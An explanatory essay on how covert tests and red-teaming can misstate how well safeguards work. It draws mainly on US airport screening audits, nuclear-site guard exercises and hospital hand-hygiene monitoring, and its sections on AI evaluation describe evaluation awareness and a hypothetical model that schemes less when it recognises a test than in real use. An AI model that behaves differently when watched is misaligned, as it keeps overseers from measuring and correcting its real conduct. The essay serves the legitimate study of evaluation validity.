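# Do covert tests and red-teaming measure how well safeguards really work?

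## What a safeguard test is supposed to tell us

In a test of US airport security that became public in 2015, an undercover agent with a fake explosive taped to his back set off the alarm at a metal detector. Screeners patted him down and missed the device. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported the case for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*. They also reported that airport security failed 67 of the 70 tests in the series, according to officials briefed on the results.

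Many kinds of organisations test themselves this way. Employers send their own staff fake phishing emails, and companies that build AI models have people or programs try to make the models misbehave. A safeguard here means any person, procedure, filter or trained behaviour meant to stop or detect harm, including baggage screeners and spam filters. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, for instance, concerns "misuse safeguards", the technical measures AI developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

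People who commission a safeguard test want to know how likely the safeguard is to catch a real attack during ordinary work. The test measures how likely it is to catch a staged attack under test conditions. Usually nobody can measure the real detection rate directly. Real bombers at checkpoints are too rare to count, and a smuggler who gets through has no reason to report it. People therefore use the test detection rate as an estimate of the real one, and the difference between the two is the test-to-use gap.

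The detection rate is the share of threats that a safeguard catches, and the miss rate is the remainder. For airports, *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), expresses the detection rate as the percentage of tests in which screening recognised a threat item and kept it out of the secure area beyond the checkpoint. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly flags. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a screener who stopped every passenger would catch every bomb. The test using the agent with the taped explosive could provide evidence only about the detection rate.

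A covert test is one that the people or system being tested have not been told about, while an announced test is one they know about in advance or can see happening. Someone always knows about a covert test. The glossary entry *Covert Testing* from NIST, the US standards institute, specifies that an organisation's IT staff do not know about the test but upper management does and has given permission. Red-teaming means testing a safeguard by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) treats "covert testing" and "red team testing" as the same thing, but whether a test is covert depends on what the defenders know, not on how they are attacked. A red team can attack a network whose defenders expect it, and a covert test can consist of one crude email.

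### Where the two rates come apart

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three things needed to infer real-world performance from a test: enough cases to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent the real ones, and robustness that carries over to inputs outside the test. Kaur writes about AI models, but the same three requirements apply to airport tests.

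The people being tested may recognise the test. GAO's auditors watched airport staff test their own checkpoints. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as he routinely did. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials hid the threat item in the same bag every time. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, acknowledges in its documents that lapses like these can make screeners appear to perform better than they do.

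Test attacks may also be harder or easier to stop than real ones. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told a House hearing in 2013 that the testers knew the agency's protocols exactly and could conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do", as Fishel and colleagues report. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, the miss rate in those tests exaggerates the danger from an ordinary attacker. With AI models, an attack success rate also leaves out harm that involves no attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, points out that most safety research assumes hostile users, although people with no bad intent also set off harmful output.

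Prevalence, the frequency of threats among all the cases a safeguard handles, is often far higher in a test than in real use. In a benchmark of adversarial prompts, every item is an attack. If a safeguard's vigilance depends on how often it encounters threats, its detection rate in such a test will not carry over to a setting where threats are very rare. Even if the detection rate stays the same, an alarm is less likely to be genuine when threats are rarer. For example, a hypothetical filter catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. When half the cases are threats, about 99 in 100 of its alarms are genuine. When one case in 100,000 is a threat, only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine.

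Then there is counting. Kaur works through a model that produces harmful output on either 0.1% of prompts or half that, where the tester wants to know which. The tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, and sees no harm. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

so a clean result is 0.77 times as probable if the model is the worse one as it is if the model is the better one. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Multiply both rates by ten, to 1% and 0.5%, and 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold. The same benchmark can therefore be adequate for common harms and close to useless for rare ones, and Kaur's formula lets a tester work out which before running anything. It does assume that the trials are roughly independent.

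A large sample of the wrong cases does not help either. GAO found that in fiscal year 2017 one of the TSA's two testing offices planned 30 scenarios, only one of which involved the expedited lane for pre-approved travellers. The TSA's own risk assessment listed 20 attack scenarios involving that kind of lane.

### People, filters and models

How a test goes wrong depends a good deal on what is being tested.

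The people being tested can be tipped off about a test. The TSA's Inspection office now sends testers to several checkpoints in an airport at the same time and has them leave after the first round. Its managers told GAO that once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, there is no reliable way to keep the news from the others.

A fixed filter works the same way whether or not it is being tested, so hiding the test from it achieves nothing. For example, a scanner that raises an alarm at a certain density responds identically to a bomb and to a good replica of one. But if the filter's makers know what the test contains, they can tune the filter to it, and a high score then reflects their familiarity with the test items. Testers therefore need to keep those items secret from the makers.

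AI models have both the screener's problem and the filter's. They can recognize a test from the content of the task, without a tip-off, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They can also be tuned to the test, because developers may train them on material close to it.

Most real safeguards combine several components. GAO noted in 2008 that when a mock bomb gets through a checkpoint, the equipment may have failed to detect it, the screener may have ignored the procedure, or the procedure may have been too vague to follow. A single detection rate for the checkpoint lumps these causes together.

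### A partly recognised test

The effect of recognition is simple enough to write down. Let a be the share of tests that the tested party recognises, d1 its detection rate when it is aware of the test, and d0 its detection rate when it is unaware. The measured rate M is the weighted average:

M = a·d1 + (1 − a)·d0

Suppose screeners recognise 40% of tests (a = 0.4), catch 80% of the items in those tests (d1 = 0.8), and catch 30% in the rest (d0 = 0.3). The measured rate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. The agency would report that its checkpoints stop half of all bombs when the true figure is 30%.

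Subtracting d0 from both sides gives the size of the error:

M − d0 = a·(d1 − d0)

Here the error is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Because the error is a product, recognition causes none unless it also changes behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes the same point about AI models, which threaten an evaluation when they recognise it and act on that recognition. In a fully announced test, a equals 1 and the test measures only d1.

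An agency can learn very little about d0 from M alone. Even if it knew that a was exactly 0.4, it could conclude from M = 0.50 only that d0 lies between 0.17 (if aware screeners catch everything) and 0.83 (if they catch nothing). *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI models. It describes two hypothetical models, one that shows some behaviour always in test-like settings and never in ordinary use, and another that shows it half the time everywhere. Averaged over an equal mix of both settings, both models score 0.5, even though the difference between test and use is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. More runs will not distinguish them unless someone scores the two settings separately.

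The tested party can also mistake a real case for a test. If that happens in a share b of real cases, the error becomes (a − b)·(d1 − d0), which is smaller as long as b stays below a. Recognition can also be a result of detection, since a screener who pulls a fake bomb out of a bag then knows it was a test. If testers only ask afterwards who realised it was a test, they can mistake this recognition for the cause of the detection. The share a should count only recognition that comes before the decision.

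The formula also doesn't determine whether d1 is larger than d0. That has to be measured, and the answer can differ between safeguards. A natural guess is that screeners are more careful when they are aware of a test. GAO had some evidence on this, because local staff and testers from headquarters were running the same TSA scenarios. The headquarters testers had no tie to the airport and could more easily stay unrecognised. In each of three half-year periods, they recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local testers did. If the attacks were otherwise equal, the difference between the two teams' results is the difference in their values of a multiplied by (d1 − d0), so (d1 − d0) must be positive. The attacks were not quite equal, since some 80 local teams assembled their own test bags from non-standard parts, and easier bags would produce the same pattern. Still, for checked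 baggage, which goes through largely automated scanners, the two teams' rates stayed within the margin that the TSA allows, roughly as one would expect if recognition by people accounts for much of the checkpoint difference.

The guess is less natural with an AI model. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a safety limit of 10%, but being in a test lowers the rate of scheming by 20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 25%, so the model does not meet the limit. But a model that took a dangerous request for a staged exercise could also become more likely to comply, because nothing real would be at stake, and the test would then make it look less safe than it is.

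### Finding weaknesses and estimating a rate

All of this matters to someone who wants a rate, but many testers have a different aim. TSA wrote in *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008), a public statement about its covert tests, that the programme exists to find and close vulnerabilities and "is not a test of how good our officers are". GAO's audit of the same year describes covert testing as a way both to identify vulnerabilities and to measure performance.

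Finding a weakness and estimating a failure rate call for different tests. To find a weakness, a tester should study the safeguard beforehand, choose the attack most likely to work and revise it when it fails. To estimate a rate, the tester has to use attacks in roughly the same proportions as real attackers would, at randomly chosen places, without improving them partway through. Pistole's complaint about his testers is a fair objection to treating 67 failures in 70 tests as a typical smuggler's chance of success, but it doesn't undermine the finding that a pat-down can miss a device taped to a man's back.

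In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that red-teaming of AI models traditionally gathered qualitative information about vulnerabilities but now increasingly produces attack success rates, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They argue that such a rate is an estimate, so the quantity it estimates must be defined. The definition has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacks draw on and how often, and what resources and information the attacker has. Without that definition, success rates of 0.65 for one method and 0.40 for another describe two particular experiments but do not establish that the first method is better, or that a system on which it fails is safer.

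Kaur adds a reason why strong attacks can be poor measures of safety. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of safe ones, its result on a given model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. Similarly, if a tester could get past any checkpoint in the country, each success would expose a weakness worth fixing but wouldn't help rank the checkpoints.

When a test result is used for a new purpose, it supports some claims better than others. One successful attack shows that the failure is possible under the conditions of the test, and Vishwarupe and colleagues class such existence claims as stable even where a model behaves differently in tests and in use. That difference weakens claims about how often the failure happens in use. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not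 mean the risks are low, because the outcome varies with the red team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

The TSA's own test results illustrate the distinction. Every quarter, its Security Operations office reported detection rates from local airport tests to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance. According to GAO's web summary of *Aviation Security*, updated since the audit, the TSA then reviewed its programme and concluded that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced a separate process, Index Testing, to track detection rates for certain threat items over time at selected airports.

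## Airport checkpoint tests and detection rates that stayed low

GAO and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, also send undercover testers to TSA checkpoints, as the TSA itself does. The inspector general audits DHS from within but answers to Congress as well as to the secretary. The 67 failures in 70 tests came from the inspector general's testing, so the TSA's doubts about its own local scores don't apply to them.

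Few of the published detection rates are official, because DHS classifies detection rates from covert tests. GAO calculated them for about 12,000 TSA tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018, but had to omit them from the audit it published in 2019. The two failure rates that people usually quote for the inspector general's tests, from 2015 and 2017, were both leaked.

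### The record from 2002 to 2025

The TSA began covert testing in September 2002, taking over from the Federal Aviation Administration. GAO's 2008 review covers the agency's national tests from then until June 2007. TSA inspectors carried mock explosives through checkpoints, put them in checked bags and tried to reach secure areas through doors and the airport perimeter. They designed the tests using intelligence on terrorist threats and the TSA's own screening procedures, so they knew much more than an outsider would. GAO reported publicly that the tests had exposed vulnerabilities at airports of all sizes, but it gave no detection rates.

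GAO also found that the inspectors did not systematically record why tests failed. One reason they gave was that a machine might not have sounded an alarm because the mock bomb was too poor a copy to set it off. That worry is reasonable, but without recorded causes, nobody could later count how many failures came from equipment and how many from people. The inspectors also did not collect information on what successful screeners were doing right.

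Testers in the 2015 round posed as passengers, according to Fishel and colleagues, but the officials who disclosed the result would not say exactly when the tests took place. Fishel and colleagues wrote of "dozens" of the busiest airports, while the March 2026 CBS News story *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* gave the number as 15. The inspector general issued a report in September 2015, which GAO describes only as identifying vulnerabilities in checkpoint screening.

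In another round of tests in 2017, the inspector general "identified deficiencies" in screener performance, according to GAO. The failure rate reported for that round comes from a source who told ABC News that 80% was "in the ballpark". This is weak evidence because it is a round percentage with no count of tests to support it.

Detection was low in both leaked results, but it may have improved between them. Screeners caught three items in 70 tests in the earlier round, a detection rate of about 4%, and an 80% failure rate in 2017 would mean a detection rate of about 20%. If both figures are right, the rate was nearly five times as high in 2017, though screeners still missed most of the items. The comparison assumes that the testers hid similar items in similar ways at similar airports, which nobody outside government can check. With only 70 tests in the earlier round, some of the difference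 could also be chance.

On 8 July 2025 DHS ended the rule, in force since 2006, that passengers take their shoes off at the checkpoint. In the latest of these audits, according to CBS News' sources, the inspector general's undercover auditors then tried to carry simulated prohibited items through checkpoints, and their report raised serious concerns about the new policy. According to a later CBS report, carried by WTOP News (2026) as *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy*, the central finding was that the TSA's scanners cannot effectively screen shoes. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025, but it is classified. The official material available to the public is mostly letters about how DHS handled the audit, while the account of the findings comes from unnamed sources and a senator's letter. None of these press reports gives a detection rate,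 so the audit does not add a third rate to the two leaked ones.

### "Super terrorists"

The inspector general's office has interpreted its test results as evidence that screening had not improved. Fishel and colleagues describe a three-paragraph summary of covert checked-baggage tests that the office published in September 2014. The TSA had spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training since an earlier review in 2009, but the auditors saw no noticeable improvement. They blamed both human error and technological failures. John Roth, then the inspector general, told Congress in 2015 that the country had spent billions on aviation security technology, yet his office's tests of certain systems had found no resulting improvement.

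The itemised spending figures support only part of that charge. The $540 million and the $11 million went on checked baggage, where automated scanners do much of the detecting, so they cannot show what the TSA got for its money at checkpoints. GAO wrote in 2008 that the TSA had spent billions of dollars over five years, but that total covers screening passengers, screening bags and carrying out new regulations. Dividing any of these amounts by a change in the leaked checkpoint rates would be meaningless.

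The TSA's best-known defence is John Pistole's claim that the testers could outdo any real terrorist. At the same 2013 House hearing, he called them "super terrorists". The agency made the same argument on its blog that year, after an investigator with a fake bomb on his body got through a metal detector and a pat-down at Newark airport. It said testers often make covert tests "as difficult as possible" because adversaries innovate.

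Pistole was speaking two years before the 67-of-70 leak, and about the TSA's own red team, so his remark does not answer Roth, although it is often used that way. Anyone who uses it against the inspector general's results would have to show that those testers had the same inside knowledge. One press account of the 2017 round suggests they did not, describing them as office staff. If that is correct, special skill at concealment can't explain many of the misses that year. But it is a single account, GAO's audit does not give the testers' background, and an auditor with no training in smuggling may still have read the TSA's procedures before the test.

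A tester's advantage over a real attacker also depends on whether the attack needs inside knowledge. Knowing which alarms screeners tend to clear quickly gives a tester an advantage, but one who tapes a device to his back and gets patted down has much less of one, since anybody could think of doing that. Without a list of the 70 attempts, nobody can tell how many relied on inside knowledge.

More basically, the objection applies only to how low the detection rate is, not to whether it improves. Suppose screeners always catch expert testers half as often as ordinary smugglers, for example 10% of the time instead of 20%. If training then raises the rate for ordinary smugglers to 60%, the rate for testers rises to 30%. The test still exaggerates the danger, but it also shows the improvement. Expertise can hide an improvement only if the testers get better as the screeners do, or change what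 they attack.

### Tests that changed

There is good evidence that the TSA's own testers changed what they attacked. The Inspection office told GAO that it builds scenarios around the most current intelligence on attack methods, and that it would generally not spend its limited resources testing a vulnerability that is already well known. Both practices are sensible for finding weaknesses, but they make the test results a poor measure of change over time.

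A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are five ways to hide a bomb, and screeners catch 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of them. Each year the testers use the method that screeners catch least often, and the agency then raises detection of that method to 90%. The first three years of tests give detection rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, so a newspaper could accurately report that the agency had failed most of its tests three years running. Yet the average detection rate across all five methods rose from 30% in the first year to 46% in the second and 60% in the third. The test results would have been the same if the agency had fixed nothing and the testers had switched each year to a method that was slightly easier to detect, but the average would have stayed at 30%.

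Other changes in testing also prevent direct comparisons between earlier and later results. Inspection says that, because of how it designed and ran its tests before 2016, the findings could not apply beyond the airports it had tested. Some testers kept returning to the same airports, where screeners might recognise them. In 2016 Inspection hired statisticians and engineers, began choosing airports at random from various regions and sizes, and standardised how testers hide each item. In one scenario that year, it ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags could get through. GAO judged the results of the new process to be of good quality. They are a sound baseline for later years, but any difference from earlier results could reflect the new test methods rather than a change in screeners' performance.

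Inspection also discards any test in which the officer has encountered the same item in an earlier test, so that remembering a particular fake bomb isn't mistaken for skill. This also excludes some tests in which the officer might have learnt from an earlier failure.

The Security Operations office, which tests whether screeners follow existing procedures, assigns new scenarios every six months. Its officials choose them largely by professional judgment, looking for procedures that screeners often overlook or perform badly, such as pat-downs. Because the tests target these procedures, the measured detection rates will stay low if officials choose well.

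All of this concerns the TSA's own programmes. The published descriptions don't give enough detail to show whether the inspector general's testers also changed their methods between 2015 and 2017.

By 2025 the checkpoint itself had changed. If scanners can't detect items inside shoes and passengers no longer take their shoes off, a screener can follow every procedure and still miss what is in a shoe. A low detection rate for such items would reflect the removal of a safeguard and couldn't show whether retraining screeners after 2015 had worked.

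### What happened to the findings

Low rates could also persist because nobody fixes the problems the tests uncover, though this is not true of individual screeners' mistakes. US law bars a screener who fails a covert test from screening again until he or she has completed remedial training. The testers also meet with the screeners and their supervisors afterwards to go over what went wrong.

After the 2015 leak, Jeh Johnson, then the homeland security secretary, ordered a mass retraining of TSA officers and an overhaul of screening procedures, according to CBS News. GAO describes how covert test results led to one change. In early 2016 the TSA analysed results from its own tests and the inspector general's, and found that X-ray operators had trouble with certain categories of object because the images took more time and attention than they could give at a busy checkpoint. The TSA therefore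 had passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags, and advised them to take out organic materials too, to give operators a clearer image. It piloted the procedure at numerous airports from January 2016, reported better detection of threats in carry-on property, and had introduced it nationwide by September 2018.

The pilot is the best public evidence that covert testing has improved a checkpoint. The evidence comes from the TSA's own documents, which give no figures for the improvement, so its size is unknown. But the pilot counts against the claim that the agency never acts on test results.

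The TSA did worse at fixing weaknesses that cut across several offices. In 2008 GAO found that the agency had no systematic process to ensure that it considered its inspectors' recommendations and recorded why it accepted or rejected them. The TSA set up such a process in 2015, in which a committee assigns each vulnerability to an office to address. By September 2018 the Inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities. According to GAO, the TSA had closed one, two years after submission, because the responsible office had changed a policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. The TSA took four, five and seven months to put anyone in charge of three of them.

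Fixes stalled mostly for administrative reasons. The process had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for reporting stalled work. A change of agency leadership in 2016 helped delay one fix for more than two years, and staff turnover in the responsible office delayed another for about as long. TSA officials also said that some fixes need new technology and the cooperation of several offices.

These nine cases are good evidence that repairs were slow, but they explain less about checkpoint detection rates than one might expect. Only three directly concerned checkpoint or baggage screening. Inspection also helped other offices put interim measures in place while cases were open. For instance, when it found explosives specialists using screening equipment incorrectly to clear passengers, it worked with Security Operations to send airports interim guidance. A backlog in a process created in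 2015 can't have caused the failures that leaked in June of that year, although the lack of such a process, which GAO had criticised in 2008, might have contributed to them.

The TSA also often did not know why screeners had failed. From 2016, Security Operations required its testers to assign every failure to one of three root causes: the screener did not know the procedure, followed it incorrectly, or did not treat it as important. When GAO observed headquarters testers, they gave the same cause for most failures and said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. An agency can respond to every test failure and still see little change if it retrains people who already know the procedure or lectures people who never learnt it.

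### An audit the TSA's leaders could not read

*A security warning, buried*, a March 2026 CBS News story, drew on letters about the shoe audit from Joseph Cuffari, the current inspector general. It reported that DHS had designated one key finding Top Secret and limited it to 13 people chosen by Kristi Noem, then the secretary. They were seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two people in the inspector general's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. The TSA's leadership was not among them, and anyone who wanted to share the finding further needed Noem's written permission. Cuffari wrote that the restriction had left his office "unable to substantively engage TSA" on the project since 18 September 2025.

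DHS policy and federal law give an agency 90 days to state whether it agrees with an audit and what it will do in response. The deadline for the report issued on 1 November was the end of January 2026. Cuffari's office asked for a response in December, February and March, and still listed the recommendations as "open and unresolved" in March.

Noem, however, had testified that DHS had already implemented all of the recommendations. In a memo of 4 March to Ha Nguyen McNeill, the acting head of the TSA, Cuffari replied that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. DHS may have made changes and neglected to tell its auditor. But the TSA would have had to carry them out, and its leaders were not allowed to read the finding that the most urgent changes would presumably have addressed.

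When DHS ended the shoe rule, it said that new technology and several layers of security would maintain standards. In March 2026, a spokesperson told CBS News that the department was confident in that layered approach and that the TSA had run more than 1,000 red team tests in the past year. The number of tests gives some indication of effort, but without the results it can't be used to rebut a finding about what scanners fail to detect.

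Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that oversees aviation, demanded on 3 April 2026 that the TSA withdraw the policy. According to WTOP News, she wrote that the inspector general had told Noem about the problem in a "Seven-Day Letter", a rare form of urgent warning, and that nobody had corrected it in the seven months since. Noem had left office in March, and her successor, Markwayne Mullin, kept the policy. Price (2026), in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*, reported on 18 November that Mullin had told a House hearing the change never put anyone at risk.

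On the available evidence, DHS left this finding without a documented response for months, in large part because of the restriction to 13 people. The audit concerns a July 2025 policy and one secretary's decision, neither of which can explain why screeners missed so much in 2015 or 2017.

### Telling the explanations apart

Slow repair could itself cause a lack of improvement, so both explanations may be true. A third possibility is harder to rule out, which is that screeners improved while the tests moved on to new weaknesses. Repeating the 2015 tests in the same way at the same airports would help distinguish the three. If the checkpoints are no better, the attempts would get through about as often as before. If the checkpoints improved but testers kept finding new gaps, screeners would now stop most of the old attempts and miss the new ones. If slow repair is the problem, detection should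 have risen for weaknesses that the TSA closed and stayed low for those it left open.

The public figures don't show which of these is right, because a total such as 67 in 70 doesn't reveal how many different methods the testers used. The pilot of the new X-ray procedure is the best evidence for improvement, and the inspector general's summary on checked baggage is the best evidence against it. They cover different parts of the airport and different years, so both can be right.

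The evidence does support a few narrower conclusions. Testers' inside knowledge cannot by itself explain why detection rates did not improve, since it would lower the rates equally in every round. The backlog that GAO found in 2018 cannot explain the 2015 failures. And if press accounts are accurate, the shoe finding describes a limit of the scanners that screener training would not remove.

People with clearance could analyze the test results in more detail. The TSA's database records the task and step at which each failed test went wrong. Security Operations officials agreed with GAO that a fuller national analysis would be useful, though at the time they had no standard process for doing one. GAO has shown that it can compare detection rates across thousands of tests, even if it can't publish them, but it has not had the chance to do so for the 2025 audit. According to CBS News, Senator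 Chuck Grassley said in March 2026 that GAO had been unable to obtain the inspector general's report or speak to TSA personnel for its own review.

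## How staff behave when they know a test is coming

The low airport scores came from tests that screeners were not supposed to expect. Staff who expect or recognise a test usually perform better, and organisations have repeatedly discovered that their covert tests were less secret than they believed. Someone may warn the staff, or the staff may recognise the testers, notice props reused from earlier tests, or learn to predict the schedule.

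### Warnings, familiar faces and familiar bombs

On 28 April 2006 auditors from the DHS inspector general's office were at Jacksonville airport in Florida, the third of 14 airports they planned to test covertly by mid-July. That afternoon a duty officer at NetHub, the TSA's message service for its airport staff, sent about 388 colleagues an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test". It described a couple who carried fake IDs, changed the date on a boarding pass to get through the checkpoint and tried to place bombs on aircraft. It also mentioned that the photograph on the woman's ID showed someone of a different ethnicity.

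The head of the TSA's Security Operations office had not approved the email and took steps to recall it within 14 minutes. At least 187 people received it anyway, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Four of them worked at three of the 11 airports the auditors had not yet visited.

Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, called the email a mistake but told a House committee that there had been "no tip off, no cheating", according to Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007). The agency argued that airport police had spread the warning a day earlier, and that the duty officer had suspected the couple of posing as federal employees. The DHS Office of Inspector General replied that nobody at the TSA had reported any such impostors to the FBI or to the agency's own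 intelligence staff. TSA officials who knew about the real tests never told the auditors about the leak, so the auditors could not change their testers or methods in response. Their silence is hard to defend, but it doesn't prove that the duty officer meant to help anyone cheat. The email was also quickly recalled, which suggests that his superiors had not planned it.

The inspector general published no test results from the 14 airports, so the effect of the email on scores is unknown. The tests mainly covered access controls run by airlines and airport authorities, although the auditors had told the TSA that they would test its screeners too. As the auditors pointed out, advance notice also ruins comparisons between airports, because one airport may do better than another only because somebody there read the email. The auditors also give some notice themselves, telling the TSA's director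 at each airport about the tests beforehand to avoid conflicts with airport operations.

Staff can also learn of a test from colleagues, without any official message. In early 2004, screeners from Jackson, Mississippi, were on temporary assignment at the nearby airports of Hattiesburg and Meridian when they saw undercover testers at work. They told their colleagues back in Jackson before the testers arrived there, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*. The TSA responded by spacing out its tests of neighbouring airports.

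The evidence on recurring props is thinner. Schneier (2007), in *New TSA Report*, relayed a USA Today story about a leaked TSA document from 2006. Testers tried to fool screeners at San Francisco several times a day, and the screeners found about 80% of the fake bombs. The document credited constant testing with making screeners more suspicious and better at recognising bomb components. That would help if terrorists' bombs look like the fakes, but if they don't, the screeners may have learnt mainly to recognise test items. The 80% figure also calls for caution because Clark Kent Ervin, a former DHS inspector general, said that past investigations had found cheating by screeners at San Francisco and Jackson, according to AviationPros' *TSA: Airport Screeners Weren't Tipped Off*. Neither account makes clear whether the cheating took place during the tests that produced the figure.

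### Guards who had seen the plan

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its guards practise against mock attackers while wearing gear that registers simulated gunshots. They therefore know they are in an exercise, but they are not supposed to know the attackers' plan.

On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. This made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain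 events would reveal which attack was starting. They judged the test results tainted and unreliable. Citing privacy law, they told only the site manager how the two guards had come to see the simulations.

The four wins are weaker evidence of an unfair advantage than they look, because the simulations may have been too pessimistic. Checking the simulations was one reason for holding live exercises, which cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each. Once two guards had seen the plan, the exercise could no longer show whether the guards were better than the simulations predicted or had benefited from knowing the plan.

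The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking plans since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would use a diversion. Others described trucks parked in advance as cover, better-prepared guards swapped in for weaker ones, and six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by. Some guards had reportedly covered the sensors on their gear with tape, mud or Vaseline so that they could not be "killed".

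The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it. Witnesses had named two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, but both denied leaking anything. They said that training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable points, which the exercises also attacked, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. This plausibly explains some of the stories about training, but not the Vaseline on a sensor. One of the two men accepted that tampering had happened years before.

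Y-12 had a similar problem nine years later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) records that inspectors found test material had been compromised during an inspection that followed a security breach in July 2012. Guards had widely circulated the questions for a written test of their security knowledge, according to AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*.

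Staff who know that a test is under way are more alert, and those who have also learned its contents know what to expect. The Y-12 guards were alert anyway, so the leak only added information that no real attacker would give them. The NetHub email had both effects, because anyone who read it knew that testers were around and roughly what to look for.

### Two sets of testers at 40 airports

For both the NetHub email and the Y-12 leak, we lack a score for the same staff tested without warning. For airports, the closest comparison is the TSA's check of its Aviation Screening Assessment Program, the local covert tests that its Security Operations office has run since 2007. In about 6,500 tests a year, locally recruited role players tried to get knives, guns or simulated bombs past the screeners. In fiscal year 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, and the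 contractor finished its first round that October.

The contractor's results differed from the local testers' at most of the 40 airports, and screeners did worse against the contractor. GAO, which reviewed the programme in 2016, reported the difference but could not publish its size because the pass rates are classified as secret.

TSA officials had already suspected that local tests weren't staying covert, because some airports had high detection rates compared with others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the 10 airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find role players the screeners wouldn't know. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs officers. A smaller one used new hires, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, a 2016 commentary on GAO's findings, adds that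 such people may look or behave like government employees in the queue, or may tip off friends among the screeners. Both are possible, but GAO reported no evidence of either.

Recognition is the most likely explanation for the gap, though the TSA was still looking for the causes when GAO reported. Timing is a poor alternative, because the local tests came first and the TSA retrained nearly all its screeners during 2015, which should if anything have helped them against the contractor. Marking is a better alternative, because a change of examiners can change a pass rate without any change in the staff. But in an example GAO describes, the insiders were the stricter markers. Pass rates on the annual certification tests that every screener must pass dipped in 2010, after TSA employees took over the marking from an outside contractor and, according to officials, applied the standards less flexibly.

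The TSA extended the contractor's work by six months, and the gap between the two sets of results narrowed. Officials attributed this to discussing the contractor's findings more often with the local directors responsible for the tests. If the directors tightened their tests, the local scores should have fallen towards the contractor's. But the gap would also have narrowed if screeners learnt to spot the contractor's people and the contractor's scores rose. The pass rates are secret, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

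### The same hands, watched and unwatched

Hospitals publish the figures that airports withhold. Staff are supposed to clean their hands at set moments, such as before and after touching a patient. Auditors stand on the ward and record the percentage of these moments at which staff do so, which is called the compliance rate. Researchers can measure the same behaviour without a visible auditor, using hidden observers or dispensers that log each use.

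Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic location system on two transplant wards for eight months to log every use of a hand hygiene dispenser and track where the auditors were. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour on average, and those out of sight 1.48 times an hour during the same periods. They had used the visible dispensers 1.07 times an hour a week earlier, and 1.50 times an hour in the few minutes before an auditor arrived. The increase therefore began when the auditor appeared and occurred only where the auditor could see.

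The same machines counted hand-cleaning in both conditions, so lenient auditors cannot explain the difference. Staff also do not appear to have merely moved their hand-cleaning from patients' rooms into the corridor, since use inside the rooms did not change significantly. The main limitation is that dispensers record how often people clean their hands but not how often they should have, so these figures are not compliance rates.

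In *Do Physicians Clean Their Hands?* (2016), Kovacs-Litman, Wong and colleagues placed two students on clinical rotations at an 800-bed Toronto hospital to record hand hygiene without the medical teams' knowledge. The students had first trained with a hospital auditor at another site until their records agreed completely on two consecutive days. They changed wards at least weekly and recorded no more than two observations per worker per day. Over about two months in 2015, they saw staff clean their hands on 799 of 1,597 occasions (50.0%). The hospital's own auditors, working openly in the same period, saw staff do so on 2,769 of 3,309 occasions (83.7%).

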